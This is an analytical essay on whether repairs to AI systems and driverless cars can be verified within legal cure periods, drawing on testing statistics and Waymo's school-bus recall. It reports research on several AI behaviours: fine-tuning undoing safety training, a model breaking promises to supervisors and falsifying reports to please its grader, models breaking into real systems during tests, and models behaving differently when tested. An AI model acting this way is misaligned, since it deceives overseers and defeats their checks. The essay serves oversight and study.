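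Some measured regressions are due to chance. On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess correctly before an update and incorrectly after it without having got worse. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times and counted only changes too large to attribute to random variation in the answers. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with the new version reliably better on 11% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of questions reliably better and 12.7% reliably worse. The 12.7% figure is less certain, because randomly swapping the labels of the two versions could produce a count that high.

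Asking each question only once was an unreliable way to detect these changes. For the Llama update, it missed 179 of the 425 questions on which performance had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 questions it flagged as changed had not reliably changed.

The losses varied by subject. On balance, Llama 3.1 got better at economics, law and psychology but worse at physics, while Qwen3 got worse at law. A law firm that switched to Qwen3 because of its higher average could have ended up with a worse model for its purposes.

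Cacioli cites an earlier large regression, in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. There is some evidence of improvement since then. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined how well models judge whether a document is relevant to a search, and found that regression rates gradually declined as model families matured. With one set of instructions, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgments that had been right. Rolling back from 3.1 to 3 brought back errors in 21.8% of the judgments the newer model had got right.

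### How later training can undo a repair

Even a repair that causes no regressions may not survive the next change to the weights. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two open models extra training to refuse harmful requests, until neither gave any unsafe answers on their test. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 ordinary, harmless examples of instructions and answers.

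After the fine-tuning, the Llama model that had received 256 examples of safety training gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of the harmful requests. The model that had received about 10,000 examples gave unsafe answers to 59.6%. The original Llama model, which had no extra safety training, went from 6.2% to 75.4%. So the model with the smaller repair had a perfect score before the fine-tuning but ended up less safe than the model with no repair. The pattern was the same for Qwen, although Guo and colleagues ran each experiment only twice.

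The researchers traced the problem to the last stages of the model's calculation. The fine-tuned model still seemed to detect harmful requests, but this no longer led it to refuse. Copying the safe model's final-stage activations into the fine-tuned model, at the point where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a fairly small part of the calculation, which ordinary fine-tuning can easily disturb.

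This also makes the repair easy to restore. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after the fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. A company could fix the recurrence with few examples, but it would have to test the model again to notice it.

Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change. After 100 ordinary examples, the two Qwen models with extra safety training gave unsafe answers to at most 2.5% of the harmful requests, so their repairs mostly lasted. The equivalent Llama models gave unsafe answers to 11% and 24.5%. After 5,000 examples, the rates rose to 16.7% and 21.2% for Qwen, and 31.2% and 58.8% for Llama. All the models had seven or eight billion weights, and the results may differ for larger ones.

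### When a customer does the training

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Suppose the pharmacy's supplier repairs its model so that it no longer recommends bromide, and the pharmacy then fine-tunes the model on product descriptions. This could undo the repair even if the descriptions contain nothing dangerous, and the pharmacy might not know there had been a repair.

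Screening the data first might not help the supplier. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), filters can catch openly harmful examples but are more likely to miss harmless-looking ones that weaken a model's safety training.

A better defence is to keep training the model to behave safely while it learns the customer's task. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods like this. The most successful one stores harmful requests along with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token, then penalises the model for moving away from those scores during the customer's training. Across three tasks and three families of models, the models still learned the tasks and gave fewer unsafe answers than after ordinary fine-tuning. The method helped even when the customer's data included harmful examples.

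The supplier has to run the fine-tuning for this to work. If a customer has downloaded an open model and trains it independently, the supplier can neither add the stored examples nor check the result. A supplier could therefore cure the flaw in its own product while copies elsewhere lose the repair.

### New versions and missing instructions

A company can also bring a flaw back by releasing a new model that it had started to train before finding the cause. This happened with ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". OpenAI first investigated after releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when the word had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. It found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4, when it noticed that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

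OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the faulty rating from its training process and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and mentions of goblins rose again in that model, although OpenAI never offered that personality with it.

The goblins were harmless, but a dangerous flaw could return in the same way. Companies often train the next model while people are using the current one. A company could repair the current model within 60 days, send an honest letter to the attorney general, and a few months later release a successor that never received the repair.

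In Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI dealt with GPT-5.5's references to goblins by adding an instruction not to mention them. It also published a command that lets users delete the instruction. That is reasonable for a harmless quirk, but safety can also depend on an instruction, filter or steering pattern staying in place. On PatchBench, Gemma refused 87.6% of the harmful requests with AdaSteer on, and would refuse only 18.2% with it off.

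### Flaws that only seem to have gone

Sometimes a flaw appears to return because the repair never fully removed it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, a proposed way to keep training on insecure code from causing wider bad behaviour. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. When they added instructions to format the answer like code, the figure was 22.3%.

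The cue can be something no tester would think of. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o mostly on normal recipes, but 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful or hostile when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. Similarly, a chatbot might stop recommending bromide in conversations about diet but still recommend it when the user has mentioned a hot tub.

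Training the model on good behaviour afterwards worked much better. The researchers took a version of GPT-4o trained only on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 helpful conversations. Bad answers fell to almost nothing on ordinary questions and to 0.41% with the coding instructions, about ten times the rate without them. Many people would accept this as a successful repair if the bad answers were not too dangerous, but a regulator could make that judgment only if somebody had tested the model with the coding instructions.

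### What engineers can catch

Software engineers have dealt with regressions and recurrences for decades, and they don't expect a repair to last by itself. When they fix a fault, they add a test for it to a regression suite, a collection of tests they rerun after every change. *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) describes the same approach for code written by AI, in which each repair has to pass the relevant security test and all of the program's ordinary tests. Engineers can also release an update to a small group of users first and restore the old version if something goes wrong.

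AI companies can do all of this. If a company added the bromide question and a few hundred variations to its test suite, it would have a good chance of noticing if a later version gave the advice again. If it also included harmless questions about bromide, it would notice if a repair made the chatbot refuse them. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a company could restore a lost repair quickly. TRAIGA requires a company to change its policies, if necessary, to reasonably prevent a repeat. The act doesn't mention such tests, but a court might expect them as part of that.

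Supporters of cure periods can therefore argue that a correction to a model lasts as long as the company maintains it. This is a reasonable reply, and OpenAI's quick response to the flattery shows that monitoring can work. But whether the fourth condition is met then depends on what the company does after the attorney general has closed the case.

A regression suite covers only behaviour that somebody thought to test, and OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI also often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, so it can miss problems that only the combination causes. A company that looks only at its average score can miss thousands of new errors, as in the example above.

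A staged release depends on users reacting badly to a flaw in order to catch it. In its small trials, OpenAI looked at how often users gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, among other measures. But it had also used such ratings to train the update. If users tended to reward flattery, that would have skewed the training and the trial in the same direction, so the trial was a poor check for flattery.

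Keeping the old version available is another safeguard. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of requests most likely to regress back to the old model. This caught between 26.7% and 30.8% of the regressions in the three cases they examined. But the old model also got some of those requests wrong when the new one would have got them right. Overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one case, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third.

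## How much testing it takes to show that a repair works

The third condition for a cure period is that the regulator can check the correction by inspection. For example, an official can open a company's website to see whether a missing appeal address has been added.

Nobody can read a chatbot's future answers, so testing a repair means asking the chatbot many questions and estimating the failure rate from its answers. The number of questions depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be.

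### The rule of three

Surgeons have a similar problem when they report a series of operations without complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues warned that a complication can still happen after such a series. They recommended a formula called the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley had explained in 1983.

The formula works for chatbots too. Suppose each test question is an independent trial with the same probability p of a dangerous answer. The probability of a safe answer is 1 − p, so the probability of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. At some failure rate, a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

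(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in n trials, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This means a chatbot with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. The approximation is good even for a small test of 20 trials, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%.

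Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations that reported no deaths or lost limbs from injured blood vessels. Depending on the series, the results were still compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

The table applies the rule to a chatbot. The last column assumes a very large service, with 100 million relevant requests a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
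|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 100 |

So a company that ran 300,000 trials without a failure could still have a chatbot that fails 1,000 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets usually contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, while companies' models process billions a day.

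These numbers apply only if none of the answers is dangerous. If one is, the company needs about 474,000 trials to rule out the same rate of 1 in 100,000. Good repairs will often fail a test that allows no dangerous answers. If a repair reduced the failure rate to 1 in 200,000, half the limit, the model would still have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials.

A small test can also be too easy to pass. Suppose the chatbot recommended bromide once in every 5,000 answers before the repair. The unrepaired model would have had a 55% chance of producing no failures in 3,000 trials, so a clean result after the repair would be weak evidence that the repair had done anything. The company should run the same test on the old version to see whether the flaw appears.

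### Hours for a chatbot, years for a car

A chatbot company can collect 300,000 answers in a little over eight hours if its computers run 100 questions at a time and each answer takes ten seconds. But one person reading them at one minute each would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, so the company needs software to grade them.

A flaw that appears only in long conversations takes longer to test. If each trial is a conversation with 200 replies, the same computers would need 69 days to run 300,000 trials. The company could use more computers, but it would also need something to play the user, because the user's messages depend on what the chatbot has just written.

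With physical products, the company may have to wait for trials to happen. Suppose a company's driverless cars have sometimes driven past stopped school buses, and the company has changed the software. If the fleet meets 200 stopped buses a day and a 60-day cure period contains 42 school days, the cars will have 8,400 encounters. If they stop correctly every time, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1 in 2,800. At that rate, one of the cars would still pass a stopped bus about once every 14 school days.

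A 30-day cure period would contain about 21 school days, and the bound would be only 1 in 1,400. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 1,500 school days, or more than eight years. If the notice arrived at the start of the summer holidays, the company might reach its deadline without any trials. These figures also assume that the company finished the repair on the first day. If it took a month to change the software, or changed it again halfway through, only the encounters after the last change would count in full.

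### Right once and right every time

Companies usually report how often a model is right on a single try, which can hide a lot of inconsistency. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found this in *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

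The questions come in 136 families of four, an original and three variations that require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers calculated the probability that 16 answers from a family, four for each question, would all be right. This measure is demanding. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right has a single-try score of 96% for that family, but only a one in three chance of getting all 16 right.

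| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Nearly every model got at least one of the 16 right in nearly every family, so the models rarely lacked the ability. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. These scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that made at least one model fail. But a company that had repaired a model could show the attorney general one good answer to each of 500 questions about salt, and some of those questions might still produce a bad answer on the next try.

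Repeated tries matter most when somebody wants the bad answer. The man who ate bromide presumably didn't keep asking until the chatbot recommended it, but someone looking for instructions to make a weapon might keep trying. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a person who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A rate that seems low for ordinary users may therefore offer little protection against a persistent one.

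The company can also repeat the test. A repair that leaves the failure rate exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time. If the company runs the test 14 times, the chance of at least one clean result is just over half, and the company could send the attorney general only that result. The attorney general would need to know about all 14 tests to interpret it.

### Failures that come together

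The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but testers often produce a large test by rewording a smaller number of questions. A model that answers one version correctly is somewhat more likely to answer the others correctly, so each extra version adds less information than a completely new question.

For the 12 best models, Kelly and colleagues measured the correlation between results within a family at 0.09 to 0.20. A correlation of 0 would mean that failing one question gave no clue about the other three, and 1 would mean that all four always passed or failed together. The correlations are low, but they matter in a large test. Statisticians who run surveys have a standard correction for related answers, which gives a rough idea of the effect:

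effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of versions of each question and r is the correlation. Suppose a company writes 3,000 questions about salt and makes 100 versions of each. If the correlations were the same as in the families of four, its 300,000 trials would be equivalent to only about 14,000 to 30,000 independent ones. If no trial failed, the company could rule out failure rates above about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, but it would be wrong to report a limit of 1 in 100,000.

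Asking exactly the same question again can add even less. About half of the models' shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half came from questions it got right only some of the time. Repeating a question helps to find the occasional failures, but finding more of the consistent ones requires new questions.

The driverless cars have this problem too. If the 200 daily encounters involve the same 50 buses at the same stops, 42 days of driving may include few of the situations the software handles badly, such as a bus stopped just over the top of a hill.

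### Test questions and real questions

Even 300,000 independent trials provide little evidence about questions the testers left out. If a flaw appears only when a question mentions a hot tub, running more trials that never mention one won't reveal it.

In one family of questions about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of the question. The models answered that version wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three versions in 11 of 324. A tester who left out the difficult version would have measured a failure rate of about 3%, compared with about 21% across all four versions. The researchers had checked by hand that the versions followed the same logic and had clear answers, so even a careful tester might not have guessed which one would cause trouble.

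A company's tests can miss serious problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including one with a similar mistake in the set-up.

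Users' requests also change after a repair. If a company blocks one wording of a harmful request, people who want the answer will try others, and they may tell each other which ones work. A test made from earlier requests won't include these new wordings. In their study of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues considered only people who don't adapt to the model's responses, so their results may understate the risk from people who do.

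The product can also change. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting their questions in July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after that. They had meant to test Gemini 3.5 Flash, but Google began sending requests for it to a newer model before they could. A regulator that spent several months designing a thorough test could find that the company had already replaced the version named in its cure letter.

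### Mistakes by the grader

A company with 300,000 answers to check will almost certainly use another model to grade them. That model can miss dangerous answers or flag safe ones as dangerous.

Missed failures weaken the bound. If the grader catches only 80% of dangerous answers, 300,000 apparently clean trials rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000. This loss is modest if the misses are random. But if the grader consistently overlooks one kind of failure, such as answers that use the formula NaBr, the test could come out clean however often that failure occurs.

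The main drawback of false alarms is the time it takes to check them. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade answers and had a different model review the ones it marked wrong. The second model flagged about 3% of these as possibly right or at least defensible, which was 0.3% of all the answers in the study. At that rate, a test with 300,000 answers would produce about 900 false alarms, which a person could read in two working days. The automatic classifier that Canesse and colleagues used was right 92.6% of the time when people checked it. An error rate of 7.4% would mean about 22,000 wrong labels in a test of that size.

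Kelly and colleagues used short questions with definite answers, which are easy to grade. Their review also covered only answers that the grader had marked wrong, so it didn't measure how many bad answers the grader had passed. Those mistakes matter most for a cure. A company could estimate them by having people read a random sample of the answers that passed, but if dangerous answers are very rare, the sample would have to be enormous to contain any. Giving the grader a few hundred known dangerous answers and counting how many it catches takes less work.

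### Training against a known test

Suppose a regulator publishes 1,000 questions about salt and tells companies that their chatbots must answer all of them safely. A company could train its model on those questions until the model passed. The score would be accurate, but it would no longer be good evidence of how safely the model answers other questions.

Test designers can reduce the risk that a model memorises the questions by keeping some of them secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. A regulator could do the same, but if it told companies which questions they had failed, those questions would no longer be secret and the companies could train on them.

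A model may also learn to do what its grader rewards instead of what its developers want. When the two agree, a model that follows the grader gets the same score as one that follows the developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these models apart. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, in which automatic graders scored its work. They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

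The researchers then gave both copies a programming task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. In the version from late in training, the copy with the task-rewarding grader broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy with the honesty-rewarding grader. In the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So by the end of the run, the model's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The gap also widened on a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

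Højmark and colleagues argue that training such a model to stop misbehaving may teach it only what earns a reward in particular settings. If so, a company could train away every failure on the regulator's test while barely changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. The experiment gives a regulator a reason to distrust a perfect score on a test that the company has trained against, but it doesn't show that training has this effect on commercial chatbots. The versions of o3 had no safety training, the researchers had planted the beliefs, and the trend was weaker on some other programming tasks.

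Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that this may partly explain a newer model's better results.

The questions from a complaint still belong in the company's regression suite, but passing them becomes weaker evidence that the repair works each time the company trains the model on them.

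### The case that testing is good enough

Supporters of cure periods can reply that most of these difficulties concern very rare failures, while regulators often act because failures are common. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time, asking 29 questions gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An official could do that in an afternoon. Outsiders can run such tests too, as Reuters did when it tested the limits on Grok's image editing. If the company then reduces the rate below 1%, it can show this with 300 clean trials. The argument is strong for the most frequent flaws, since a short test can expose a false cure letter or support an accurate one.

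Companies can also run far more trials than they would get by waiting for new users. A chatbot company can replay users' old requests from its logs to the repaired model. A car company can simulate thousands of encounters with school buses overnight, changing the weather or the bus's position each time. Replayed requests don't show how people will react to the new answers, and a simulation can leave out whatever confused the real cars. But the car company can check its simulation by seeing whether the old software fails in it about as often as it did on the road.

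Anthropic's investigation of its security incidents shows how much a company can search. In August 2026 it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It published the results on September 9, so the work took less than six weeks. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. However, an earlier, quicker search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out the set of transcripts containing it.

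Testers may also be able to estimate the risk of rare failures before they occur. Jones and colleagues calculated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model had answered it safely. They used the ten riskiest questions to fit a line showing how the highest risk grew with the number of questions, then extended it to much larger numbers. From 900 questions, they tried to predict the highest risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

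That would greatly reduce the testing needed, but a factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a legal limit. If the forecast is 1 in 100,000, the true rate could be 1 in 10,000. The method also needs test questions that come from the same source as the real ones, and its quickest version uses the model's probabilities, which an official with access only to the app can't see.

Some statisticians think the rule of three is too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should use everything they know about a risk, because a deliberately cautious figure can lead to bad decisions: "It is better to be candid than conservative." *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism builds up when someone combines several such figures. If a company has installed a filter that replaces every answer containing the word "bromide",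 an engineer can read the code and predict what it will do with that word, so it would be silly to insist on 300,000 trials. But nobody can read the repair to a fine-tuned model in that way, and most of the other knowledge about it will come from the company, which has an interest in closing the case.

The law doesn't usually require certainty either. Texas requires new policies that "reasonably prevent" a repeat, and in most American civil cases the court only has to find a claim more likely true than not. The 95% level is a scientific convention. If a regulator accepted 50% instead, which roughly matches the civil standard, about 69,000 clean trials would be enough, rather than 300,000. That would help a company with short tests, but the school-bus case would still take nearly 350 school days.

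Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, would go further and automate the whole process. They argue that AI systems change so quickly that a manual check may be out of date before it ends. In their proposal, one program inspects the system and reports any violation to a second program, which repairs the system and triggers another inspection, until the first program finds no violations. This would suit a flaw that keeps returning, because the inspections could continue after the cure period. But changing a model until it passes a fixed inspection is a form of training to the test, and Marino and Lane regard wrongly passing a system that breaks the law as an especially serious mistake. The inspecting program would need questions that the repairing program had never used.

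### What a company can show before the deadline

Whether a deadline leaves enough time to verify a repair depends on what the company claims to have fixed. The table uses the figures assumed above: 200 school-bus encounters a day and a chatbot that can answer 300,000 short questions overnight.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Possible in 30 or 60 days? |
|---|---|---|
| The company has added a warning, an instruction or a filter | The new text or code, and a look at the product | Yes |
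| The chatbot gives the dangerous answer to the question in the complaint less than 1% of the time | The same question 300 times, with no failures | Yes, within hours |
| The failure rate on an agreed set of questions has fallen from 10% to below 1% | Tests of the old and new versions, with questions the company hasn't trained on | Yes |
| The chatbot fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 ordinary short questions | At least 300,000 varied questions, typical of real use, and a grader that people have checked | Sometimes, if the company has good logs |
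| The cars fail at fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses | 3,000 clean encounters, or 15 school days | Yes, during term |
| The cars fail at fewer than 1 in 100,000 stopped buses | 300,000 clean encounters, or 1,500 school days | No, unless the regulator trusts a simulation |
| The repair has not damaged other behaviour | Tests of that behaviour, including harmless requests close to the harmful ones, as in PatchBench | Only for the behaviour that somebody tests |
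| Nobody can get round the repair | No finite test is enough | No |
| The flaw won't return after the next update | A test of the updated version | No, because the update doesn't exist yet |

Extending the deadline from 30 to 60 days changes few of these answers. It doubles the number of school-bus encounters and gives a chatbot company more time to make the repair and write a good test, but it doesn't help with the last two claims. A company in Virginia or Utah that promises "no further violations" makes both claims about its model, however many clean trials it attaches to the letter.

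## Waymo's school-bus recall

In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, updated its robotaxis because some of them had driven past stopped school buses. A year later federal officials were investigating whether the update had worked. Companies' cure letters usually stay private, but vehicle recall reports are public, so outsiders can compare what Waymo said it had fixed with what its cars did afterwards.

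### Atlanta and Austin

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a school bus in Atlanta from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and children were getting off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and continued down the other side. On October 17 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so officials thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

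In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and November 20, an average of 1.5 a week. Its lawyers listed them in a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). According to the letter, Waymo had assured the district on November 5 that software updates were in place to resolve the problem, but five of the violations happened after that. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

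The five violations are weaker evidence against the update than they seem. Waymo installed it between November 5 and November 17, so some or all of the five cars may have had the old software. But those dates also mean Waymo's assurance was premature, if the district described it accurately. An attorney general who accepted that assurance as a cure letter would have closed the case before most of the cars had the repair.

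On November 24, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it planned a recall. According to Particle.news' *Waymo to File Voluntary Software Recall Over Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses*, the district reported another violation on December 1, two weeks after every car had received the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo announced a recall on December 5 but would not suspend service around schools. Waymo filed the recall on December 10.

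### What Waymo repaired

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release from August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but set off again because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it. The recall update gave staying stopped for the bus priority over moving out of its way.

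This was a regression. The feature had been in the cars for some time and did not cause this problem until Waymo changed a different part of the system. Waymo did not say whether the new prediction method was a learned model, but the mistake resembles what happens when fine-tuning a chatbot on one subject changes its answers on another.

Waymo repaired the flaw quickly. Its engineers found the cause in October, and on October 30 the company decided to send out the fix before the next regular release. The last car had the update 56 days after September 22, the date of the first incident that Waymo later traced to this cause. Supporters of cure periods for software could point out that Waymo finished the repair within 60 days without facing a penalty, although NHTSA had opened its inquiry by then.

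Waymo linked 12 citations to the flaw, all from September 25 to November 14. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by November 20. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because not every violation leads to a citation. But some of the Austin violations may have had a different cause, in which case fixing this flaw would not have prevented them. The update included other improvements around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

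The standard recall form has a field for "estimated percentage with defect", and Waymo entered 100%. The field makes sense for a faulty brake part, which a car either has or doesn't have. Every Waymo car had the faulty software, but that doesn't mean every car failed at every bus. Waymo wrote that it had installed an update after "successful validation", but it didn't explain what it had tested or give a failure rate for before or after the update.

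### The remote worker's answer

Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo car coming the other way stopped and sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, reconstructed these events partly from video. It published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), in March but has not yet determined a probable cause.

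The November update could not have prevented this. It was meant to fix cars setting off to avoid blocking a bus, but this car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer. So at least part of the flaw lay outside the model, with a human operator. The software was also at fault, because it needed, or at least requested, help recognising the signals and then followed the operator's wrong answer despite two extended stop arms.

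Waymo could respond by training its remote workers better, consulting a second worker, or keeping the car stopped whenever it detects a stop arm. Retraining the car's model to recognise buses would help only if it made the car request help less often or flag a worker's wrong answer. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the remote workers' role and the criteria they used to let a car proceed.

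Whether the January 12 incident counts as a recurrence depends on how the original violation is described, though the students getting on the bus were in the same danger either way. If a notice had described the violation as releasing software that made cars start moving to avoid blocking buses, Waymo could say that it had cured this and that the new incident was a separate problem. If the notice had described it as passing stopped school buses, the violation would have been continuing.

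Two days later another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on a special-needs route. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). That suggests the last citation came in March, about four months after the update.

### Recalls and recall queries

When a manufacturer finds a safety defect in its vehicles, US law requires it to notify NHTSA and repair the defect for free. The manufacturer's report describes the defect, the vehicles affected, how it learned of the problem, and the remedy. It usually has to write to owners as well, but Waymo owns all its cars and had already updated them over the internet. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. Waymo called this recall voluntary, meaning it filed without an order.

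A recall doesn't necessarily take a car off the road, and NHTSA can keep investigating the defect afterward. If officials doubt that the remedy works, they can open a recall query, which is an investigation of the recall itself. A query can lead to another recall, or NHTSA can close it without further action.

| | Vehicle recall | Cure period under Texas's AI law |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The manufacturer or NHTSA decides that there is a safety defect | The attorney general sends a notice |
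| Time allowed for the repair | No fixed number of days to develop one | 60 days |
| If no repair exists yet | The manufacturer files anyway and adds the remedy later | The attorney general can sue after day 60 |
| What the public can read | The defect, the chronology and the remedy | Usually nothing, unless somebody obtains the letters |
| What happens after the company reports a fix | NHTSA can go on investigating and ask whether the fix worked | The attorney general can't sue over a cured violation, and a new violation needs a new notice |
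| Does anyone independent have to test the fix? | No | No |

Both systems share the weakness in the last row, since each starts by relying on the company's own account. The recall system's main advantage is that officials can keep asking questions afterwards. NHTSA left its inquiry open for 11 months after Waymo filed the recall, and it could seek penalties of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million, if Waymo did not answer its questions.

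Recalls leave companies with uncertainty. A business that cures a violation in Texas knows the matter is over, whereas Waymo could still be answering questions about a software update a year later. That burden seems reasonable when the company itself can't be sure the repair worked.

### What the recall query found

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), officials refer to "a large number of reported incidents" and report that "a majority" of those identified in the earlier inquiry happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety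 Violations* (2026).

This shows that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the repair, but the repair may still have made it less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly 35 weeks of school followed before the query began. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 35 in the second, nearly two-thirds would have come after the repair, even though the rate had fallen from 2.2 a week to one.

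The fleet has probably also grown. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a recall of 4,488 in November 2026. More cars would normally meet more buses, so the number of incidents could rise even if each car became more reliable.

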